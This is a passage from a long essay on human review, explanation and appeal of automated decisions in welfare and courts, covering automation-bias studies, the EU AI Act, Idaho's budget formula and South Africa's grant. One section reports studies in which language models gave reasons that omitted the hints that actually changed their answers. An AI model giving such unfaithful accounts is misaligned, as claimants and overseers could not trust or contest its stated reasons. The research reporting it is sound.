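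Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of such a score, with 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. But they wrongly predicted reoffending, or failed to predict it, about as often as judges without the score. A later analysis suggests this was partly because the tool's own recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' unaided decisions, and were needlessly harsh on bail.

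Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show judges relying too much on automated advice. That seems fair for risk scores, but it does not easily extend to a benefits office. A bail judge can read the charges, listen to the defendant and form a view without the score, whereas a caseworker who sees only "income: 1,050 euros" has no other information to check the figure against.

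As with the AI Arbitrator's drafts, the rate of agreement is weak evidence of whether anyone is checking. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. A perfect reviewer would do the same if the system were right that often. Frequent overrides are no better evidence, because a reviewer could change outcomes at random. The reviewer in the 10,000 claims changed 3.9 per cent of the outcomes, and changing the same number at random would leave 8.5 per cent wrong.

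Averages also hide large differences between reviewers. In a study of 62 judges covered by the same review, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they noticed relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Others gave weight to an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct.

Reviewers may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert, which is evidence against automation bias in that setting. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over biased fraud checks on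 childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

### Checking a language model's work

A risk score is a single number, whereas a language model gives the reviewer pages of text to check. The Los Angeles study is one of the few to measure how well people check such text in law. Worledge and colleagues first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented any judgment. In another 10 per cent the creditor should have received less, and 32 per cent had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. The court reviewed requests manually, so rubber-stamping evidently happens without automation too. In a random sample of about 90 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had a major defect.

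The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned some students a "Default Assistant" based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster.

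The results include both d (defects caught) and f (valid cases wrongly rejected).

| Type of defect | Number of defects | Caught without / with the assistant | Valid cases wrongly rejected without / with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent any judgment | 11 | 73% / 82% | 18% / 9% |
| Should reduce the sum | 18 | 61% / 94% | 7% / 9% |
| Creditor can correct it | 44 | 86% / 89% | 31% / 18% |

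In the first row, 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect. Someone who approved everything unread would have been wrong 11 times, or in 5.4 per cent of reviews. Students without the assistant caught eight of the 11 but rejected about 35 valid requests, for an error rate of about 19 per cent. Students with the assistant caught nine and rejected about 17 valid requests, for an error rate of around 10 per cent.

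Approving everything produces the fewest errors, but a wrongful judgment can cost a debtor part of every pay packet, while most creditors in these cases are companies that can afford to contest a refusal. Unaided review is worth having if a wrongful judgment is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful rejection. With the assistant, review is worth having if it is about twice as bad. Many people would accept either ratio. However, the figures for such serious defects are fragile because the assistant's benefit in catching them rests on a single case.

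The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they sometimes accepted an error that unaided students avoided. Students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements and slightly less accurate on the other. The study did not show that this difference was statistically significant. It is therefore much better evidence that the assistant helps reviewers than that human review improves the assistant's accuracy.

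It probably helped that the assistant answered narrow questions and showed its evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while links to relevant evidence helped them check. They also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of help. Highlighting passages cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

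A summary can also leave out something as important as Nadia's loan. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats such faults as unavoidable and proposes flagging likely omissions and unsupported claims for the reviewer.

A complete draft judgment is even harder to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners found misplaced reasoning and citations of provisions that do not exist. GPT-4.1's answer was well written but included a problem that was not in the case. The examiners remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model graded the same answers and gave very different marks from the examiners.

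Even judges have let such text through. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings containing invented quotations and allegations after litigants pointed out the errors. The institute attributes this to automation bias, but it may also be that nobody compared the text with the sources, which is a different failure with a simpler remedy.

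Lawyers have the same trouble. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. They also tested how well five models could detect such errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best, GPT-5, found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0 per cent. If both figures come from the same counts, only about four in ten of its warnings were justified. Looking up every flagged citation would let a lawyer catch most of the errors without deleting the many good citations flagged by mistake.

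### Twelve assumptions and Article 14

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) explains that under Article 14, the overseer must understand how the system works and what its limits are, and be able to override, reverse or stop its output. Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs the system. Another article requires the organisation using it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

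The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets essential public benefits and helping judges to establish facts or apply the law. It also covers similar tools for settling disputes out of court, so a European version of the AI Arbitrator could fall under Article 14. But software that only executes rules written entirely by people is generally not "AI" under the Act, so Article 14 would probably not cover the program that refused Nadia's claim or many other rule engines. The Act also exempts some tools that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks. Kastanas and Pavlidis see a gap here, because a tool that is not formally high-risk is not subject to these duties even if it seriously affects someone's rights.

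The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The table compares these assumptions and the EDPS's examples with Article 14 and its accompanying duties.

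| Mistaken assumption | An example of how it fails | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | Overseers must be able to understand its limits and detect anomalies |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of heart attacks | No express duty to hand cases over |
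| Its output does not influence the reviewer | Radiologists did worse when the suggested rating was wrong | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| With a person supervising, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score | The duties also cover many systems that only assist |
| The reviewer has the authority to disagree | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam grades had no power to change the algorithm | The user must give overseers authority |
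| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control | No express duty to measure how well they do together |
| The reviewer has usable controls | Advisers at Polish job centres could hardly assess how well a result fitted the person | Overseers must be able to disregard, reverse or stop the output |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians did worse with wrong advice and a simple explanation | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly |
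| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge a cancer program's unsafe advice | Separate duties on accuracy and risk management |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges in the Basque Country often lacked training in using a violence-risk score | The user must choose trained, competent overseers |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian | No minimum time per case or maximum caseload |
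| Reviewers have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices | No rule on performance targets |

The Act's strongest provisions cover the power to override, but it does least to ensure that people have the time and incentive to use it. The Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014 to 2019 shows why time and incentive matter. Advisers could formally change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The Act's duty to give overseers authority might have ruled out such a ban, but Article 14 does not limit how many people one adviser may have to deal with.

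Reviewers' incentives are harder to regulate. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer in a benefits agency under pressure to cut spending may likewise notice overpayments more readily than underpayments.

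Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) identifies a deeper problem. Organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. In law the problem is less severe when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, as a caseworker may after phoning Nadia, even if the software is better at adding up payments.

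### Ways to make reviewers better

One remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers decide before they see the software's output. The EDPS says that some AI-assisted radiology works this way, and that the delay can reduce the bias. But it also uses up the time the software was meant to save. The Los Angeles assistant saved time mostly because students could check a quoted date faster than they could find it in some 55 pages, and a reviewer who decides first has to search those pages anyway. A sensible compromise might be to have reviewers decide first in one randomly chosen case in 20. The agency would then also learn how often its staff and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

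An agency could measure d more directly by planting errors. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they missed one. An agency could similarly insert invented claims that contain a mistake, such as a loan counted as wages. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, d is about 40 per cent, give or take 14 points. To estimate f, the agency would also have to plant claims that the software had decided correctly. The method only works for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and reviewers may become good at spotting the planted kind while missing others.

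Protecting time for review can require fewer extra staff than it might seem. The research assistants who established the correct answers for the Los Angeles study took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. Reviewing 30,000 requests a year would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each and about 7,050 hours at 14.1 minutes. The difference is roughly three full-time posts, in a court whose default judgments can lead to thousands of people losing wages. But more time won't help much if managers still reward staff for volume, as they did in Robodebt, where many employees processed debt notices without a proper review.

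Public opinion may not push agencies to pay for those hours. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a person's. Overall, the difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, although among Black liberals it only shrank. The paper calls the resulting danger "human-washing", meaning nominal oversight that makes a flawed process look legitimate.

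Training seems to help, but there is little evidence that it helps people catch errors. The EDPS reports that direct exposure to system failures during training can reduce automation bias. In a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). But they may not actually check more, and careful students are more likely to have noticed a fabrication in the first place.

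*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on training, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistani courts, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The JudgeGPT training moved judges away from using the assistant for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving their own text. In districts where the share of judges with both JudgeGPT and the training to use it was at the median, courts resolved an estimated 6.3 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but the appeal rate is a poor measure of errors because a party who doesn't notice a mistake won't appeal.

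Recorded reasons for overrides would help supervisors investigate racial differences like those in Virginia. But if only overrides need a reason, approving takes less work, and tired reviewers will tend to approve. The agency can reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

Recorded reasons are more useful if a second person reads them. The EDPS recommends this "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, but the result depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose both are like the reviewer in the 10,000-claim example, who caught 40 per cent of the errors and made 2 per cent of the right outcomes wrong, and that they make their mistakes independently. If either can change an outcome alone, they catch 64 per cent of the errors but make almost 4 per cent of the right outcomes wrong. In total, 5.6 per cent of outcomes end up wrong, which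 is worse than having no reviewers. If both must agree to a change, 4.2 per cent end up wrong.

The second rule also adds little work, because the second reviewer reads only the 390 cases that the first wants to change. But the second reviewer, reading the file afresh, blocks 120 of the 200 good corrections. A note such as "the 600 euros are a loan, see the messages of 3 March" should prevent many of these mistakes. If such notes led the second reviewer to accept 80 per cent of the good corrections and 10 per cent of the bad ones, 3.6 per cent of outcomes would be wrong.

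## Reasons and records that make a decision contestable

A second official can act on a colleague's note that the 600 euros were a loan, but someone must first tell the agency about it. Only Nadia and her brother know of the loan, and whether she mentions it depends largely on the letter refusing her claim.

### Two letters for one refusal

To challenge a decision, a person needs to know that the agency has made one, which facts it relied on, which rule it applied, and why the rule gave that result on those facts. The person also needs a way to answer. Suppose the agency sends Nadia a short letter:

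> We have refused your claim for income support for March because your income is above the limit. You may ask for a review.

It could have sent her an itemised letter instead:

> We have refused your claim for income support for March. We counted two payments into your account as income, 450 euros from your cleaning work and 600 euros from your brother. Together they come to 1,050 euros, and the benefit is for people with an income below 900 euros. The law counts money from work, business or investments, but not money you have to repay. If we have counted a loan by mistake, you can send us anything that shows this, such as a text message, by 30 April. A caseworker will read it and can change the decision.

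With only the short letter, Nadia might send in her payslips, which would prove a figure the agency has never doubted. The itemised letter lists the 600 euros and states that loans don't count as income. A claimant who has never read the statute may assume that any money in her account is income, so without that statement she could read an accurate list of payments and conclude that the agency was right.

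The agency can produce the itemised letter automatically if its system keeps the two payments separate, but not if one step passes on only the total. The letter would have to leave out some of the statute's exceptions, because listing them all would make it too long to be useful. For example, it could mention loans only when the agency has counted money from a private person.

### Explanation and justification

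An explanation of a decision describes how the program reached the result, whereas a justification gives the reasons why the result is legally correct. In Nadia's case, the program added up both deposits and compared the total with the limit. That accurately explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, because one of the deposits was a loan.

An appeal on the merits mainly needs the justification. Whoever hears the appeal can read the text messages, find that the 600 euros were a loan and grant the benefit without knowing anything about the software. The explanation matters more when the complaint is about the process. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, note that English courts reviewing an official decision generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was. The decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing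 irrelevant, and must not rely on incorrect facts. If a program had counted Nadia's postcode against her, she could not learn this from a letter that justified the refusal on other grounds.

How much a person needs to know depends on what they want to contest. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason. If she learns that her career breaks counted against her, she can send evidence that her employer encouraged her to take them for training. If she sees the definition, she can argue that it is biased against people who take parental leave, and a regulator could make the same argument on behalf of every applicant.

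One popular kind of explanation tells people what would have changed their result. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, note that this suits how people ask questions, since someone who asks why a thing happened usually means why it happened instead of something else. But the agency could truthfully tell Nadia that she would have qualified if her income had been just over 150 euros lower, and this would not help her find the mistake. She might even cut her working hours. Leofante and colleagues object that such explanations ignore the possibility that the decision rests on wrong or incomplete data. An explanation about a single fact would help Nadia more, such as that she would have qualified without the 600 euros from her brother.

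### Reasons from a model and reasons from a chain

Some systems can describe only how they work in general. One example in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) is ADELE, a pilot tool that predicts case outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria but cannot explain how it arrived at a particular prediction. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law, then to give reasons for each classification. Those reasons look more useful to someone preparing a challenge, but they may be merely plausible rather than faithful to how the system actually reached its result.

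A language model can give a convincing reason for its answer that played no part in producing it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the question changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an agency would have to test the one it uses.

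An unfaithful reason can be easy to rebut, but rebutting it may not change the decision. Suppose an end-to-end model refuses Nadia's claim because her file resembles those of people the agency refused earlier, but the reason it gives is that she earned 1,050 euros from employment. She can prove that she earned 450. If the agency runs the model again, her file will still resemble the others, so the model may refuse her again and give a different reason. She could disprove each reason and still not get the money, unless a person with the power to decide the case afresh takes over.

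In a component system, if Nadia's objection succeeds, a caseworker corrects the label from "wages" to "loan" and the later steps run again, which changes the result. The agency also learns that the mistake was made in finding the facts. If a language model does the labelling, its stated reason for choosing "wages" may still not reflect how it made the choice. But the label is a claim about Nadia's own bank account, so she can tell that it is wrong whatever reason the model gives.

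### What to record at each stage

A letter has room for only a few reasons, so a reviewer also needs the decision record. But that record covers only one case, and the cause of a mistake may lie years earlier. Cobbe and colleagues therefore propose "reviewability", a framework for keeping records from the time an organisation decides to get a system until someone investigates it. They designed it for machine learning, but it also fits the rule engine in Nadia's case.

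| Stage | What to record | What it could reveal in Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, its expected effects on people, and the contract with the supplier | Whether anyone asked how the software would recognise a loan |
| Building | The source of the data, the choices developers made in preparing it, and the test results | Whether the tests included a claimant with a loan |
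| Use | Inputs, outputs, software version, what staff did, and what happened after the decision | That the program counted the 600 euros as income with no document to support it, and that nobody opened the file |
| Investigation | Audits, their findings, any changes made, and what the agency disclosed to whom | Whether an earlier audit had found the same fault |

Cobbe and colleagues want a record of what actually happens while the system is in use, because daily practice often differs from the official procedure. The agency's manual may require a caseworker to check every payment from a private person, while the log shows that nobody did. The record should also include the software version. If the agency updates the program in April and Nadia appeals in May, running her claim again may give a different answer without showing how the program handled it in March.

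The contract with the supplier can matter as much as the system's log. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated a rent subsidy because another company owned the system and held intellectual property in it. An agency should secure access to such information before it signs the contract. Cobbe and colleagues also think many gaps in the records are unintentional, since the people who build and run systems may not realise which information a court or regulator will later want.

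Recording everything would also be a mistake, because it takes a great deal of storage, buries the useful entries and creates a privacy risk. Nadia's bank statement may reveal her doctor, her church and her debts, none of which the agency needs to explain how it treated two payments. Cobbe and colleagues want the information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate to its purpose and understandable to the person who will use it. Nadia needs to see the two payments and the rule applied to them, while an auditor looking for a pattern needs the labels from thousands of claims but can usually do without the names.

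The framework is still a proposal. The paper doesn't test whether reviewers with these records find more errors, and it calls for research on how to put the framework into practice. The records also help Nadia only if someone reads them. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the public should have to understand and evaluate the models that make decisions about them, and their framework gives more of that work to regulators, courts and the organisations.

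### A case as a graph of arguments

A log records what happened, but not which fact would change the result. Computational argumentation is meant to show this by representing a case as a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow means that one argument attacks another. The standard theory goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A program accepts an argument when it has rejected all its attackers, and rejects an argument when it has accepted at least one of them. It therefore accepts any argument that has no attackers.

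Suppose Nadia has told the agency about the loan but sent no evidence. The graph then has three arguments:

- A: The agency should refuse the claim, because her income was 1,050 euros.
- B: Her income was only 450 euros, because the other 600 were a loan.
- C: The agency cannot treat the 600 euros as a loan, because nothing in the file shows a promise to repay.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. B was the only argument attacking A, so the program accepts A and refuses the claim. Nadia then sends the text messages of 3 March, which add an argument D that attacks C: the messages contain a promise to repay.

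```
D (messages)  →  C (no promise in file)  →  B (loan)  →  A (refuse)
```

| Argument | Without the messages | With the messages |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | Accepted | Rejected |
| B: the 600 euros were a loan | Rejected | Accepted |
| C: no promise to repay in the file | Accepted | Rejected |
| D: the messages contain a promise | Not in the graph | Accepted |

One new fact has reversed the result without any change to the rules. Nadia could also have seen from the graph beforehand what to send, because C was the argument she had to defeat. Leofante and colleagues think this makes the method suitable for contestation. In their view, a contestable system has to explain its decisions, take in the other side's grounds, respond to them and correct any errors. They think most current explanation methods only give a single answer.

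The graph is less helpful when the evidence conflicts. If Nadia's brother told the agency that the 600 euros were wages for work in his shop, "loan" and "wages" would attack each other. A cautious program would leave both claims and the refusal undecided until a person decided whom to believe. Some versions of the method break such ties by giving each argument a numerical strength, but somebody has to choose the numbers.

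A more basic problem is that drawing the arrows is a legal decision. Under C, Nadia has to prove that the money was a loan. A designer could just as easily have started with the argument that nothing in the bank record shows the 600 euros came from work, and drawn an arrow from it to A. The program would then have rejected the refusal before Nadia sent anything. Both graphs are logically sound and differ only in who has to prove what, which the law should decide but a programmer may decide by accident.

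Formal methods for weighing arguments have had little testing on real legal disputes. Freedman and colleagues (2024) had language models produce arguments for and against factual claims, then weighed them with one such method. On questions of general knowledge and medicine, this was about as accurate as letting the same models reason in the ordinary way, so weighing arguments formally need not reduce accuracy much, at least for checking facts. Prajescu and Confalonieri, who favour the method for law, list validation in courts among the open challenges. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which the chance to contest a decision affected how fair people found the system, but that doesn't show that people get wrong decisions corrected.

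A useful experiment would give two groups of volunteers a mixture of right and wrong refusals, one group with an ordinary letter and the other with the arguments in plain words. The researchers could then count how many wrong refusals each group spotted and how many right ones it disputed. They would have to test a program that uses the argument graph to make its decisions. If a different model makes the decision and software draws the graph afterwards, the arguments may be as unfaithful to how the decision was made as any other reasons written after the fact.

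### The secret budgets in Idaho

In 2011 the US state of Idaho told adults with developmental disabilities that it was cutting the money for their care at home or in the community. The class action that followed, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, alleged cuts of up to 42 per cent, according to Courthouse News. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says that when the claimants' side asked how the state had calculated the amounts, officials replied that this was a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho reports that its lawyers obtained an order that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas, and that a federal appeal court upheld the order in 2015.

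An assessor filled in a form about the person's needs, and a simple spreadsheet formula started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives one claimant's figures. The formula started her budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and then made further adjustments. This component system was fully readable, but it had been a black box to her because the state would not show her the components.

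Claimants needed more than the published formula to contest their budgets. An assessor copied some of the scores by hand from a 20-page booklet onto worksheets, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy it or use it at their hearings, because a publisher held the copyright. The court found that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because claimants could not prove a mistake in a document that the hearing officer wasn't allowed to see. It suggested disclosing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a confidentiality order.

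In an internal review, staff could raise a person's budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No statute or regulation defined that phrase, and staff did not give reasons when they refused an increase. The court ordered the state to write down the standard and to give reasons. It also ruled that the state could not confirm a cut until someone competent had committed to helping the person with the appeal. Nearly 39 per cent of the people in the programme had no legal guardian, and one coordinator said most of her clients could not read the notice.

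The court also found the budget tool itself unconstitutional because it was unreliable, not because it was secret. The state had started with records from 3,512 people, but errors and gaps left only 733 that its statistical software could use. By the state's own estimates, the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. Uncovering these problems took years of litigation, and the court awarded the claimants $400,234 in legal fees for four years' work. An itemised letter lets a person correct the facts in her own case, but finding out that a formula is based on bad data takes experts with access to the records.

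Idaho later tried to keep secret another assessment method, the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states and the District of Columbia use. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported that a federal judge refused to allow the secrecy.

### What European law requires

The European Union's main case on secret scores began when an Austrian mobile phone operator denied a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, and CK sued again.

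Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An expert in Vienna had recommended giving her the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same method over the surrounding year. The court disagreed about what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The company must explain clearly and briefly "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result.

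The words "actually applied" should rule out a reason that only sounds plausible, such as one that a language model invents after the decision. If the score that led to CK's refusal differed from the one the company sent her, the company has to explain the difference. The judges thought that in a case like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That could be inadequate if the data are wrong, but a separate right of access lets people see the data. Nadia would need both an explanation that the agency added up her deposits and a list that includes the 600 euros.

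The judges ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. They also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may still have to rely on a judge's assessment of a document she never sees. The ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after she first won in Austria.

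This right covers only decisions that software makes without human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't have that limit. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on output from one of the high-risk systems the Act lists, other than those for critical infrastructure. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, which an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets to mean that the GDPR takes precedence.

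It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027. Both sources predate the amending law that postponed the Act's main high-risk duties, and the amended article contains no date of its own.

Which right Nadia could use would depend on how the agency had built its system.

| How the agency decides | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
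|---|---|---|
| A rule engine decides alone | Yes | Probably not, because such software is generally not "AI" under the Act |
| A rule engine proposes and a caseworker decides | Probably not | Probably not |
| An AI system decides alone | Yes | Gives way to the GDPR |
| An AI system proposes and a caseworker decides | Probably not | Yes, if the system is high-risk |

The "probably not" entries under the GDPR assume that the caseworker's step counts as the decision, a question the EU court took up in an earlier case, SCHUFA. If that step does count, an agency that puts a caseworker after its rule engine improves its oversight but may no longer have to explain the result under EU law. Nadia would then depend on national law to get reasons for the decision.

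## Appeal against an automated decision

Even a full explanation doesn't get Nadia her money. Someone with power over the decision has to review it, and her chances depend on what that person is allowed to read and order.

### From a second run to a court

| Level | Who decides | New evidence | Does the program run again? | What this level can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program again | The program | Only if it has a field for it | Yes | Whatever result the program gives |
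| Internal review | Another official of the same agency | Usually | Often | A new decision, unless the official has to accept the program's result |
| Merits review | An independent tribunal | Usually | Only if the law makes its calculation binding | A new decision, or a fresh decision by the agency |
| Review of legality | A court | Rarely | No | The end of the decision, or of the rule behind it, usually with a fresh decision by the agency |

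Running the program again helps if something in the file has changed, for example if the bank has since supplied a missing payer's name. Otherwise a rule engine will refuse Nadia every time, because it gives the same answer to the same facts. A language model may give different answers. If a model granted her claim in 30 per cent of runs, three attempts would give her a 66 per cent chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.7³). This would be a poor way to allocate benefits, because people who kept trying would do better than people who accepted the first answer.

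Internal review is cheap and fairly quick, and an official who reads the text messages can settle the matter in minutes. But the official works for the body that made the mistake. In 2017 it emerged that one of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' performance targets for internal reviews was to uphold 80 per cent of the original decisions. Such a target gives reviewers who know of it a reason to uphold a doubtful refusal.

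A tribunal conducting a merits review is independent of the agency, but it is normally bound by the same rules as the official who made the decision. If a statute entitles a person to the amount a formula produces, the tribunal can correct the facts that go into the formula but must accept the result. It could find that Nadia's 600 euros were a loan, but not that the 900 euro limit is too low for someone with overdue rent.

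A court reviewing legality can strike down a regulation or declare that the agency has misread the statute, which most tribunals can't do. Someone challenging a bad rule is therefore better off in court, but a tribunal is the better place to correct a factual error. A person who faces both problems may need both proceedings, though people without money for food can rarely wait for either.

### The South African grant

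South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without an income during the pandemic. In April 2022, regulations made an electronic platform the only way to apply. Gaffley, a legal scholar in Johannesburg, describes the grant as the country's first large-scale, fully digital grant programme.

Twala's judgment (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* describes the checks. Software searches for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with the applicant's bank how much money they received that month, and anyone who received more than R624 fails. If the results differ, the bank check prevails.

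Both checks make predictable errors. People remain in a database after they have lost the job or left the course that put them there. The campaigners who brought the case relied on a 2021 report by a South African research unit, which found that some of the unemployment data was more than a year old. The report estimated that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent. The bank check registers every deposit, whatever its purpose. In Daily Maverick, two lawyers who took part in the later appeal give the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral, applies for the grant a week later, and is refused because of those deposits.

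That person could appeal within 90 days, again only on the electronic platform, to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. But the regulations barred appellants from submitting any evidence or information that the agency had not received with the application. The application form had no place to upload anything beyond the answers it asked for, so the person could not submit a receipt from the undertaker at either stage.

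The number of people on the grant has moved a great deal. The figures up to 2023 come from the judgment.

| Date | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | over 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | just over 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

According to Gaffley, approvals fell to 5.6 million because of the new digital process. That may be partly right, but the April 2022 regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. Approvals halved because applications halved, while the share of applicants approved hardly changed. The main obstacle that month therefore seems to have been applying, or knowing that one still qualified, rather than a stricter check. The share approved dropped later, even though a settlement had raised the threshold to R624 by then.

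More recent counts differ. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports about nine million approvals in July, while allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports about eight million recipients in November. Both can be true, because the parties agreed in court that 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants did not receive their money in a given month. An appeal against refusal does not help those applicants, because the agency has already approved them.

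An appeal also doesn't help people who never manage to apply. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the campaigners' claim that the online-only rule shuts out roughly 14 per cent of eligible people. Those people are never refused, so they have nothing to appeal against and aren't counted in appeal statistics.

### The High Court's ruling and the state's appeal

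The Treasury told the court that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as the bank check. It argued that it would be unreasonable to refit the agency's offices for a less efficient way of applying, and that leaving loans and gifts out of the calculation could raise the cost of the grant by up to R60 billion a year.

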